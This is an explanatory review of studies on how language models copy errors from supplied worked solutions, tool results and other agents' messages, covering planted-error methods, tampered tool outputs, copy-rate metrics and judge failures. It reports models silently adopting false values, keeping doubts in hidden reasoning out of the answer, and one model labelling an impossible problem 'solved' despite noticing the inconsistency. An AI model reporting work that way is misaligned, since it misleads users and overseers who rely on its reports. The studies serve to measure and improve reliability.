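# How errors in worked solutions pass between instruction-tuned language models

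## What does it mean for a model to copy an error from a worked solution?

A language model copies an error when its input contains a step-by-step solution with a mistake in it and the model bases its own answer on the mistaken value. A step-by-step solution, whether complete or partial, is called a *worked solution*. It may come from a person, from earlier in the same conversation, or from another language model. The last source matters more and more because developers now connect models so that each continues the previous one's work. One wrong number early on can then lead to a wrong final result, even when the last model could have solved the whole problem by itself.

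### Models, turns and agents

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to make an instruct model or a reasoning model. An *instruct model* is trained to follow instructions. It answers without a long separate phase of reasoning, though it often sets out its steps in the answer. A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) gives OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Developers make reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can verify, or by training on a teacher model's reasoning text.

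Whether a model copies an error can depend on the mode it runs in. Qwen3, a family of open models, has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put a *planted error*, a mistake inserted on purpose to trace its effect, into text that the model would read as its own. Qwen3-14B then reached the right answer about 12% of the time in non-thinking mode and 84% in thinking mode.

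Both kinds of model read a conversation as one continuous text. A chat template divides that text into turns and labels each with a role: *user* for the person asking, *assistant* for the model, and other labels for system instructions and tool results. The model then writes the next assistant turn. It may not have written the earlier assistant turns, because a developer can put any text under that label. Tsui inserted errors as simple as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, placing the same false statement in the user's question in some runs and in the assistant's reply in others.

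An *agent* is a language model that a program runs on a task, often with tools such as a calculator or a web search. A *pipeline* links agents in sequence. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of instruct models for mathematical word problems. The first agent extracted the quantities, the second set up the calculation, the third computed and the fourth formatted the answer. Each later agent received the previous agent's output as its input, a step called a *handoff*. The agent that produces a message is *upstream*, and the agents that receive it, or anything built on it, are *downstream*. Some pipelines, including this one, hide the original problem from the later agents, which leaves them little to recompute from.

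Commercial chains of models have the same structure. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes four language models that act as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer in financial analysis. The first model puts a company's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, so any profit margin the analyst calculates from it will also be wrong. *AgentAsk* (2025) compares this kind of damage to a mistake in one spreadsheet formula that makes every later chart wrong.

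### The pens

A shop sells 17 boxes of 24 pens at 3 dollars a pen and has costs of 200 dollars. How much profit does it make?

| Step | Correct chain | Chain with the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Pens sold | 17 × 24 = 408 | 17 × 24 = 398 |
| Revenue in dollars | 408 × 3 = 1,224 | 398 × 3 = 1,194 |
| Profit in dollars | 1,224 − 200 = 1,024 | 1,194 − 200 = 994 |

Suppose another model supplies the first line of the right-hand column, and the receiving model then multiplies 398 by 3, subtracts 200 and reports 994. Both of its steps are valid arithmetic. The multiplication turns the 10 missing pens into 30 missing dollars, and the subtraction leaves that shortfall unchanged. Someone who checks only the receiver's lines will find no mistake, because the one false statement was in the input.

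The error is also plausible. The wrong product, 398, ends in 8 like the true one and is off by less than 3 percent, so a reader has to do the multiplication to catch the error, because a rough estimate of "about 400" would not reveal it.

Researchers produce solutions like this deliberately. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a paper on the effects of training models on answers that contradict their own beliefs, includes a method for doing so. A language model writes the solution and makes one natural error, such as reading off the wrong quantity, dropping a term or getting a single product slightly wrong. Every later step must use the wrong value as if it were right, so that the solution is consistent after the error, and the correct answer must not appear anywhere in the text.

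A checker could find the error in the pen solution because it contains a false equation, but many wrong solutions contain none. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed solutions to word problems and could locate a false equation in only 32.9% of them. In the others, every equation was true and the error lay elsewhere, often in a misread question or a wrong plan. For example, a pen solution that added the costs to the revenue would give a wrong answer even though its equation, 1,224 + 200 = 1,424, is true. A handoff can also remove a false equation. If the upstream agent passes on only "398 pens in stock", the receiver can discover the error only by going back to the 17 boxes.

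### Four responses

A receiver can handle the 398 in four ways, and the final number alone does not tell them all apart.

A model may copy an error silently. It reports 994 without warning that the supplied value is wrong or unchecked, so the answer looks just like a sound one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that agents usually did this when they adopted false content. The experiments corrupted the results that agents received from web searches and from a program that executes code. Of the final answers that adopted the false content, 4.2% warned the user.

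In silent recomputation, the receiver also makes no comment, but it gets the right answer. It works out 408 for itself and arrives at 1,024 without mentioning the discrepancy. This is good enough for the person who wanted the profit figure, but the next agent to read the faulty solution gets no warning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) saw models recompute silently often. A study that counts only explicit objections will therefore underestimate how often models avoid an error.

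*Flagging* means saying in the output that the supplied material contains an error. A receiver that flags and corrects the error writes that 17 × 24 is 408, not 398, and continues from 408. In *When Tools Lie*, for example, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a calculation tool and secretly altered one of its results. The tool returned 88/5 for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3. The model wrote out the calculation, noted that it came to 16 and that the tool's result appeared incorrect, ran the calculation again and submitted 16. The set-up required the model to reconsider its answer before finishing.

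In the remaining kind of response, the receiver flags the error but still answers wrongly. With the pens, it might remark that 398 does not match 17 boxes of 24 and then report 994 anyway. Or it might reject 398, miscalculate the product as 418 and end at 1,054. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports something close to the first variant. The problem described a beam resting on a bed and included a gauge reading that contradicted the rest of the description, so no valid solution existed. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the stated model of the bed, but still returned a solution with the status "solved". The smaller Haiku 4.5 took the reading as given and built its answer on it. The second variant fits a result in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026). On a test with objectively right answers, five models revised their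 wrong first answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their correct ones, which means that they could tell the two apart to some degree. Their accuracy hardly rose after revision, so noticing an error is evidently a separate ability from repairing it.

A reasoning model may express doubt in its chain of reasoning but leave it out of the answer. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false result from the code program. The reasoning contained the correct value in 64% of these runs for one model and 73% for the other. A user who reads only the answer sees none of this, so these borderline cases belong with silent copying.

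### Where the flawed solution sits

The 398 can reach a model from three places. A student may paste an attempt into the *user's message* and ask the model to finish it. The model's *own earlier turn* may contain the error, either because the model made it or because someone wrote it there. The value may also arrive in a *message or tool result from another agent*. The last two can be hard to distinguish in a pipeline, because one model's own answer becomes outside material for the next. The label on a message may also not match its real origin, since a program may pass on another agent's report as a tool result or as if a user had typed it.

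The rate at which models copy an error in one part of the prompt may not hold when the error appears in another. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, six models adopted a false output from the code program in 40.2% of runs when a tool call returned it, in 1.8% when the user reported it, and in 3.8% when it appeared in the prompt as background material. For false summaries from a second language model, the three rates were nearly equal, at 39.0%, 36.7% and 37.4%. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) likewise found little difference between errors in the user's message and errors in the assistant's earlier turns. On problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 39% on average when the user suggested a wrong answer and by 37% when the wrong answer was in the assistant's earlier turns.

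Chen and colleagues planted wrong intermediate values, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in different parts of a model's context. Qwen2.5-72B, an instruct model, adopted these errors about 83% of the time when they appeared in its own earlier thought, but at most 3.3% of the time when they appeared in a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. The difference has to do with how models treat conversational roles.

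The 3.3% that Chen and colleagues report for a tool result is far below the 40.2% found by Yang and colleagues, but the set-ups differ considerably. Chen and colleagues used sums that a model can easily check, and their prompt asked the model to review the reasoning. Yang and colleagues told their agents to use the tool, and the agents called it themselves for logarithms and powers to three decimal places. These differences probably account for much of the gap, but no one has varied them one at a time across both designs. For now, there is no general ranking of the three places, and a copying rate is hard to interpret without knowing where the error appeared, what kind of error it was and how the request was worded.

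### Why models should often use supplied work

Saying that a model "trusts" a value means only that it uses the value without recomputing it. This is often the right thing to do. Li and Goyal describe large models that handle difficult derivations and leave routine sub-steps to smaller ones. This division of labour saves computation, but the saving would disappear if the large model redid every sub-step.

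Supplied work is also usually correct, and often more reliable than the receiver. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models on arithmetic problems without a tool, and the models solved 85.3% on average. The six models that they tested further reached 99.8% with a tool that returned correct results. A receiver that always preferred its own result would lose most of that gain. Models do sometimes wrongly prefer their own results. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports on an audit of more than 32,000 solutions in which a model combined its own reasoning with tool results. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the two, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

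Making a model more suspicious in general is therefore a poor way to stop it copying errors, because it may also reject corrections. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked four recent models factual questions and added a claim in favour of a particular answer. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy, which is sensible in itself. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source with better credentials, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 held back even when this source's suggestion would have corrected its mistake, so its low rate with users does not by itself show that it is the safer model.

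A user needs the receiver to build on the supplied value when it is correct (408) and to stop when it is wrong (398). A model that does the same thing in both cases fails to meet this need. Yang and colleagues varied the size of the error in a code tool's output and found that the models adopted larger errors only somewhat less often. The models adopted the false number in 35.5% of runs when it differed from the true one by a factor of at most two, and in 24.5% when the factor was between two and about a hundred. Inability to solve the problems was not the main reason. On problems the models had solved correctly without the tool, they still adopted the smaller errors 33.5% of the time, almost as often as on the whole set.

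## How do researchers plant errors and measure copying?

Researchers distinguish copied mistakes from those the receiving model made itself by checking whether the model's final answer is the *planted answer*, the one that the planted error leads to. In the pen problem, the planted answer is 994. A receiver that reports 1,054 has made a different mistake.

### Planting the error

The most controlled method is to take a correct solution and change one thing. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a typical instruction, which tells a language model to edit the solution and record the wrong answer it now reaches. In the example, Sara buys four apples at $2 each and two oranges at $3 each. In the edited solution, the oranges come to $5 instead of $6, so the total is $13 instead of $14.

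If an edited solution states its wrong answer, the receiving model can simply repeat the last number. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this by having GPT-5 make small changes, such as negations and swapped words, so that the text implies the wrong answer without stating it.

Even small edits can reveal which solutions contain a planted error. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, pairs correct worksheets with versions containing a planted error. In one of its tests, every correct worksheet has 11 steps and every planted one has 10, so a checker could detect the error by counting steps. Across the wider set, a rule based on missing steps would catch only 2% of the errors.

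A more serious doubt is whether planted errors resemble the ones models make. They can in multiplication. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a program that planted errors reproduced nearly all of a model's own mistakes. Evidence from other tasks is less reassuring. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that answers questions from a database and withholds doubtful answers. The system withheld 70–90% of answers with the kinds of planted error that a language model had to judge, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced unaided. Detection rates measured on planted errors therefore probably overstate how often real errors are caught.

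Another design adds a false step and a forced answer line, which is a closing line that states a wrong result. Bu and colleagues did this to the first agent's output in their pipeline. A program can add such a line to almost any numerical solution, and the wrong value is easy to recognize. However, any copying may be due to this line alone rather than the false step.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) separated the effects of the reasoning and the final answer line by combining right and wrong versions of each. Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruct model, answered 300 school mathematics problems in each combination. With a correct answer line, it scored 100% after correct reasoning and 95% after wrong reasoning. With a wrong answer line, it scored 40% after correct reasoning and 2% after wrong reasoning, so the answer line mattered far more than the reasoning. The effect was weaker in larger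 models. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer line after correct reasoning in 63–100% of cases, while Qwen2.5-32B did so in about 1%. A forced answer line therefore tests whether a model adopts a stated answer, but for small models the result is weak evidence of whether they would build on a wrong intermediate value.

Researchers can also tamper with a tool result before the agent sees it. This puts the error in a realistic place, since the agent requested the value, but the agent sees the error only if it calls the tool. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi assigned a false result to 248 runs, and in 27 of them the agent never called the targeted tool. They excluded those runs, which would have made the agents look more careful than they were. They also corrupted at most one call per run, so an agent that repeated the call got the true value and could recover without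 noticing the error.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a variant that alters the request instead. When the agent asks about London, a program changes the request to Manchester, and the tool returns a correct answer about Manchester. Either way, a tool result usually comes without steps, so these experiments test how much the agent trusts a bare value. They cannot show whether visible working makes an error easier to catch or more persuasive.

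The most realistic test material is another model's failed attempt, which may contain several unmarked errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected wrong drafts from the three strongest open models on each task. They gave each tested model one draft, two drafts or none, and sampled 16 answers per question. Their main comparison was of accuracy, so it does not show how often the tested models repeated a draft's wrong answer. They kept only problems that the source models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the results provide little evidence about easy tasks. This selection left 10 of the 30 problems from one 2024 competition.

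### Three rates and an invented case

The three main measures are simple ratios and differences:

- **Copy rate** = answers equal to the planted answer ÷ all answers given with the flawed solution
- **Accuracy drop** = solo accuracy − accuracy with the flawed solution
- **Flag rate** = answers that report an error in the supplied material ÷ all answers given with the flawed solution

*Solo accuracy* is the share of problems that the model solves when given only the problem. Suppose a model solves 180 of 200 problems alone and then attempts all 200 again with a flawed solution in the input.

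| Answer with the flawed solution | Solved alone | Not solved alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 108 | 0 | 108 |
| Planted answer | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Other wrong answer | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The copy rate over all problems is 74/200, or 37%. Over the problems the model could solve, it is 60/180, or 33%. Solo accuracy is 90% and accuracy with the flawed solution is 54%, so the accuracy drop is 36 points.

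Only the 33% figure isolates copied errors that the model could have avoided. The 37% figure includes 14 problems that the model got wrong anyway, where the flawed solution only replaced one wrong answer with another. The accuracy drop excludes those problems but includes errors that weren't copied. The 36-point drop represents 72 lost problems, and in 12 of them the model gave a wrong answer other than the planted one. The longer prompt may have confused it, or it may have made an unrelated mistake. The drop would be the same if all 72 answers were unrelated to the planted one. It would also shrink if the correct parts of a flawed solution helped the model with problems it could not solve alone.

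Yang and colleagues report both versions of the copy rate, which they call the *adoption rate* and the *override rate*. The two rates are similar when models can solve most problems themselves, as with the code tool. They differ more for web search, where the 14 models answered only 54.7% of the questions correctly without searching. The models adopted a plausible false search result in 68.0% of all cases, and in 56.4% of the cases where they had known the answer.

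The flag rate needs a separate count. If 40 of the 108 right answers and 4 of the 74 planted ones mention an error, the flag rate is 44/200, or 22%. This excludes the 68 right answers that don't mention an error and includes the 4 planted answers that do.

### Controls

An accuracy drop measures the effect of a planted error only if the two runs differ in nothing else. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B solved 83% of 120 problems in a single call, but a four-agent pipeline built from the same model solved only 57% with no error planted. Using the single call as the baseline would therefore attribute to the error 27 points that the pipeline lost without it. Bu and colleagues divide accuracy with the error by accuracy in an identical pipeline without it. When all the later agents saw the original problem, this ratio was 0.69. Dividing the same accuracy by that of the error-free pipeline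 that hid the problem gave 1.06, which would wrongly suggest that the error helped.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise compared paired runs with the same model, workflow and settings, and also varied where the error entered. Averaged over six workflows, accuracy fell by 16–27 points, depending on the model, when the error was in input that all agents shared, and by roughly 2–4 points when only one agent received the error. Studies that plant the same false statement in different places can therefore report very different damage.

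Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. Bu and colleagues set their models to pick the most probable next word each time, which should make the output almost fixed, but up to 4 of 120 answers still changed between correct and incorrect on a second run. A gap of 3 points in such a test may therefore be due to chance. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi ran part of their experiment three times and got the same outcome in 57 of 60 combinations of model, problem and condition. All three exceptions involved a corrupted result. Repeated runs also give a better idea of what a model can do alone. Yang and colleagues counted a problem as solved without the tool only if at least two of three attempts were right. In the invented case, a second solo run would show how many of the 12 other wrong answers might be ordinary lapses.

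Researchers also include runs with a correct solution to measure how often models flag work that has no error. Without these runs, a model that objected to everything would have a perfect flag rate. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi required their two models to review their work, each model wrongly flagged 1 of 31 correct tool results, or 3.2%. This is reassuring, but 31 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The database system described above did much worse, withholding between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers. Part of its 70–90% success with planted errors therefore came from withholding answers indiscriminately.

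### When the judge miscounts

A program can compare two numbers, but longer answers usually need another language model as judge. If the question to that judge is badly worded, the judge may count an answer that flags an error as one that copies it. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes this happening in a study of travel planning. Three Claude Haiku 4.5 agents (a planner, a booking agent and an advisor) planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination and airport. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent received everything its teammates wrote.

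The judge compared each output with six true facts and marked every fact that any statement in the output contradicted. The average share of contradicted facts rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them, and Rodrigues at first took this as evidence that the wrong destination had spread through the team. But the judge had also counted warnings as mistakes. When a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task said Barcelona, the judge marked the destination as contradicted.

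For the re-score, three other language models labelled each fact in the saved outputs by whether the output stated a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value, or left the fact out. When the score counted every appearance of a wrong value, messages still raised the rate, by 0.200. When it counted only wrong values that an agent stated as its own, the rate changed by −0.021, which was indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs from planners and advisors that had received the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong city to someone else and one gave the right city.

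The original increase of 0.265 is not a valid measure of copying, but some copying may still have taken place. No human has checked the labels, and the prompts asked agents to report conflicts. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, 2 of 40 such outputs adopted the wrong city. In 40 new trials per condition with Haiku, messages lowered the rate at which agents stated wrong values as their own by 0.051 if both judges had to agree, and raised it by 0.016 if one judge's vote was enough.

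Judges can also miss errors. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, audited a metric that counts a solution as a success only if its answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions and altered the reasoning and the final answer separately. All the edits were simple text replacements, so the correct verdict was known in advance. Three judges then read every version, including R1-distill, which is the smallest of the three and the one the metric uses.

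| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges did react to a wrong final answer, but they were more lenient when the reasoning agreed with it. This is a problem for studies of copying, because when a solution carries a planted error forward, its reasoning also agrees with its wrong answer. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered numbers, so some of those changes may have been harmless. This caveat does not apply to the leniency towards consistent wrong answers, because there the edit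 changed the final answer itself.

When a study has to rely on a judge, people can check a sample of its verdicts. Yang and colleagues had people check whether an agent had adopted the false content in both tasks that needed a judge. The judge agreed with the human majority on 98.5% of 200 search answers and 94.4% of 126 cases from the summarising task.

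## How often does a wrong worked solution spoil the answer?

A wrong worked solution can cut a model's accuracy by more than half or barely reduce it. The loss depends on the model, how plausible the error is and what the prompt asks for. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 cover most of this range. All four report losses of accuracy, and two also counted a form of copying, though neither count is an exact copy rate.

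Some studies report the loss in accuracy in percentage points, and others report it as a relative drop. A fall from 50% to 40% is a drop of 10 points but a *relative* drop of 20%, because the model lost a fifth of its right answers. Several headline figures are relative, so they look larger than the same loss in points.

### One wrong equation

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran the test closest to the pen problem. They gave 13 models the first steps of a correct solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. In a second version, a program changed the result of one equation.

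| Model | Right answers after a correct start | After one wrong equation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | −35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | −25 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% | −8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | +1 |

The 13 models lost an average of 18 points of accuracy. (The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini's drop as 7 points, but its results table gives 25.) These losses are measured against a run that included a correct partial solution, rather than against the models' solo accuracy. A correct start probably helps a weak model, so its loss against solo accuracy may be smaller.

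In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini copied the error. The supplied steps said that 42 + 14 buttons made 54, and the model halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Other planted errors were much easier to spot, such as 9 × 4 = 15 and 40 − 7 = 89, the second of which Gemini 3 Flash called a typo before using 33. The small losses of the large models therefore show that they usually reject obvious errors, but are weaker evidence about a near miss such as 398 for 408.

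Aravindan and Kejriwal also altered the solutions while leaving the correct values in place. Irrelevant remarks between the steps lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, and missing steps lowered them by 2.2. So the 18-point drop came from the wrong value and not from general clutter. Another version kept the correct equation but followed it with a sentence saying that the problem's author thought the result was something else. This lowered scores by only 2.8 points on average. Gemma 3 4B lost 7 points instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini gained 2 instead of losing 25. Attributing the wrong value to someone else may have made the models less likely to use it, but the solution also still contained the correct value.

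In one problem from that version, someone does 30 squats and adds 5 each day, and the planted sentence claimed that 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't copy the 4, but it answered 60 instead of 45 because it took the daily increase itself to grow by 5. The false claim apparently caused the model to misread the question.

Some models had more trouble with changes of unit. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which prepared these solutions, wrote 160 minutes as 9,600 seconds, and GPT-4o-mini gave 9,600 as its answer to a question about minutes. GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points on such problems, compared with an average loss of 8.6. The paper's abstract gives a 20–30% loss even for the largest models, but in the paper's table none of them loses more than 8 points. Some questions don't name a unit, so an answer marked wrong may state the right amount.

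### A wrong formula from the user

Students are more likely to choose the wrong formula than to write that 9 × 4 = 15. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitated likely mistakes, such as a wrong formula, on 400 mathematics questions. In one, the model must find the depth of a canal that is 14 metres wide at the top and 8 at the bottom, with a cross-sectional area of 550 square metres. The user offers "some initial thoughts", in which the area equals the depth multiplied by the difference between the two widths. That formula gives a depth of about 92 metres, while the correct one, which uses the average of the widths, gives 50.

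Feng and colleagues first ran each model without the false equation and kept only the questions it got right, to exclude those it couldn't solve anyway. They then ran those questions again, with and without the equation. In a third condition, they prompted the model to point out and correct any errors by the user.

| Model | No false equation | False equation | False equation, told to correct errors |
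|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 98.2% | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (reasoning) | 90.2% | 33.6% | 77.1% |

The first column is below 100% because models don't solve the same questions every time. Llama-3.2-1B failed on more than a quarter of the questions it had just solved, even when the prompt contained no error.

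Across the eight instruct models, the false equation caused a relative drop of 13% to 66%, or 12 to 51 points, when the prompt did not tell models to correct errors. The abstract's range of 10% to 72% comes from the runs with that instruction. For the reasoning models, the relative drop was 7% to 63% without the instruction and 4% to 20% with it, and the abstract again gives only the range with it.

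The study also reports something close to a copy rate. According to an automatic check, the written reasoning followed the false equation in 41.75% of cases with the default prompt and in 31.00% when the prompt asked for corrections, regardless of whether the final answer was right. With the default prompt, 63% of the cases that followed the equation ended in a wrong answer, so roughly a quarter of all cases with that prompt both used the error and failed. These rates are approximate because the human annotators who tested the check agreed only moderately on what counts as following the equation.

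When asked for corrections, the models made a correct repair in 48.25% of cases, made a faulty one in 34.75% and attempted none in 17.00%. The share of cases in which Llama-3.2-1B attempted a correction rose from 2.25% to 51.50%, but nearly all of the added attempts were wrong, and its accuracy fell.

Correcting the false equation didn't fully restore the models' accuracy. When Feng and colleagues wrote the true equation into the first step of the models' reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model came to within 20% of its accuracy without the false equation, and the 11-billion-parameter one to within 13%. The correction helped less when they inserted it later in the reasoning.

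### Suggested answers and repeated mistakes

In a June 2026 study, Nam and colleagues use the term *pigeonholing* for the way a bad context confines a model to a narrow set of answers. They tested ten models on ten tasks, some of which, such as taking a side on a controversial claim, have no right answer. Their main result is a relative performance drop of 38–40% in three commercial models. The 38% is the average of the 39% and 37% losses on the problems about shapes. In absolute terms, the average losses were 22 points for errors suggested by the user and 20 points for errors in the assistant's earlier turns, and they differed greatly between the models.

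| Model | No error | Error in two earlier assistant turns | Error suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

The two averages are nearly equal, but Sonnet 4.6 lost 6% of its right answers when the mistake appeared as its own and 19% when it came from the user. GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% in both conditions.

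These errors were answers without steps, in the form "I think the correct answer is ...". Nam and colleagues usually planted the mistake that the model made most often on that problem. If the model never got a problem wrong, they planted a random whole number up to 100. A model's most common mistake is presumably harder for it to reject than a random number, but the model would also sometimes have made that mistake even if it hadn't been planted.

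In the coding tests, the models did receive complete solutions, in the form of programs that failed. Accuracy fell by 36% on average when five failed attempts appeared as the assistant's own, and by 45% when the user suggested one. These figures are presumably relative too, and they average to the headline figure of 40%. But for each model, the researchers chose 50 problems that it had failed on its first try, so the drop is measured on problems the model could not reliably solve, and the scores don't show which model resists errors best.

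A smaller coding test measured how often models reuse a supplied solution, though the solutions were correct. Nam and colleagues took five problems and supplied working programs with an unusual approach, such as a table of all possible answers in place of a calculation. The three commercial models used the same approach in 5% of attempts without a supplied program, 55% when the user supplied it, and 41% when it appeared five times as the assistant's own work. (The paper's text gives 28% and 20% for the last two, but its table shows that these are average counts out of 50 attempts.) Sonnet 4.6 reused the supplied approach the most, in 80% and 85% of attempts in those two conditions, although it had lost the least on the shape problems. This suggests, though from only five problems, that its resistance to wrong answers is not a general reluctance to use supplied work.

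The study tested small instruct models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and varied how often the mistake appeared. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets.

| Model | No error | One assistant error | Five assistant errors | One user error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |

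The abstract states that performance drops by a further "14+%" as repeated mistakes rise from one to five. This figure is the difference between the relative drop after one error and the relative drop after five. Qwen3-4B, for example, lost 10% of its accuracy after one error and 24% after five. The difference was about 15 percentage points for this model, 18 for Qwen2.5-3B and 21 for Gemma-2-2B. In absolute terms, the four extra errors lowered the three models' accuracy by between 8.5 and 10.3 points.

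All three small models lost more from one wrong suggestion by the user than from one wrong assistant turn. Qwen2.5-3B lost 30 points from the user error and 10 from the assistant error. The relative losses from a user error were 23% to 51% in the small models and 19% to 61% in the commercial ones. The two groups were tested on different tasks, so these ranges are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that a commercial model is safe by default.

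Nam and colleagues also measured the share of wrong answers that matched the planted one on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. After one user error, the share was 89% for Qwen2.5-3B and 47% for Qwen3-4B. For Gemma-2-2B it was 35%, hardly more than the third expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. These shares exclude right answers, so they are higher than the copy rates. Together with the two Qwen models' accuracy on the same questions, they imply copy rates of roughly 83% for Qwen2.5-3B and 30% for Qwen3-4B, assuming that every wrong answer named one of the options.

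### Failed drafts that the model must check

Reasoning models can lose accuracy when the prompt contains failed drafts, even if it asks them to look for mistakes. Cheng and colleagues, who call this loss *contextual drag*, tested 11 reasoning models in early 2026 on eight tasks from mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The prompt contained one or two failed drafts and told the model to go through each one step by step, stop at the first fatal error, declare the draft correct or incorrect and then write a full solution. The table shows results for two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 (10 selected problems) and HMMT 2025 (21).

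| Model | AIME: no draft | AIME: one draft | AIME: two drafts | HMMT: no draft | HMMT: one draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75% | 98.75% | 95.00% | 99.40% | 99.40% |
| GPT-5 | 88.75% | 88.13% | 86.25% | 91.07% | 84.82% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.75% | 67.50% | 63.13% | 80.36% | 65.48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25% | 43.75% | 43.75% | 61.01% | 48.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.62% | 30.63% | 20.62% | 42.26% | 34.23% |
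| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88% | 17.50% | 21.25% | 58.63% | 20.54% |

Each model answered each of the ten AIME problems 16 times. After seeing one wrong draft, GPT-5 got one fewer of its 160 answers right, and GPT-OSS-20B got 55 fewer. The "10–20%" drops in the paper's abstract are percentage points, and many results fall outside that range. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, which the researchers gave only to the eight open models, one wrong draft lowered accuracy by 23 to 36 points. Accuracy rose in a few cases. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Llama, for example, went from 5% to 7% on HMMT 2024. A model that solves almost no problems has little accuracy to lose, and the correct parts of a draft may help it.

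The losses in the table combine the effect of the wrong draft with the effect of the instruction to check it. Given a wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 21% on HMMT 2025 with the instruction and 42% when Cheng and colleagues removed it, which eliminated more than half of its 38-point loss. The instruction may also have inflated the steep fall on AIME. On GPQA, however, the instruction helped the two Nemotron models by 8 to 10 points.

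#### Inherited structure

A model may reject a draft's numbers but still follow its plan. To detect this, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four whole numbers, using each number once and only the basic arithmetic operations. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The *tree edit distance* between two attempts is the smallest number of changes (adding, removing or relabelling a node) that turns one tree into the other.

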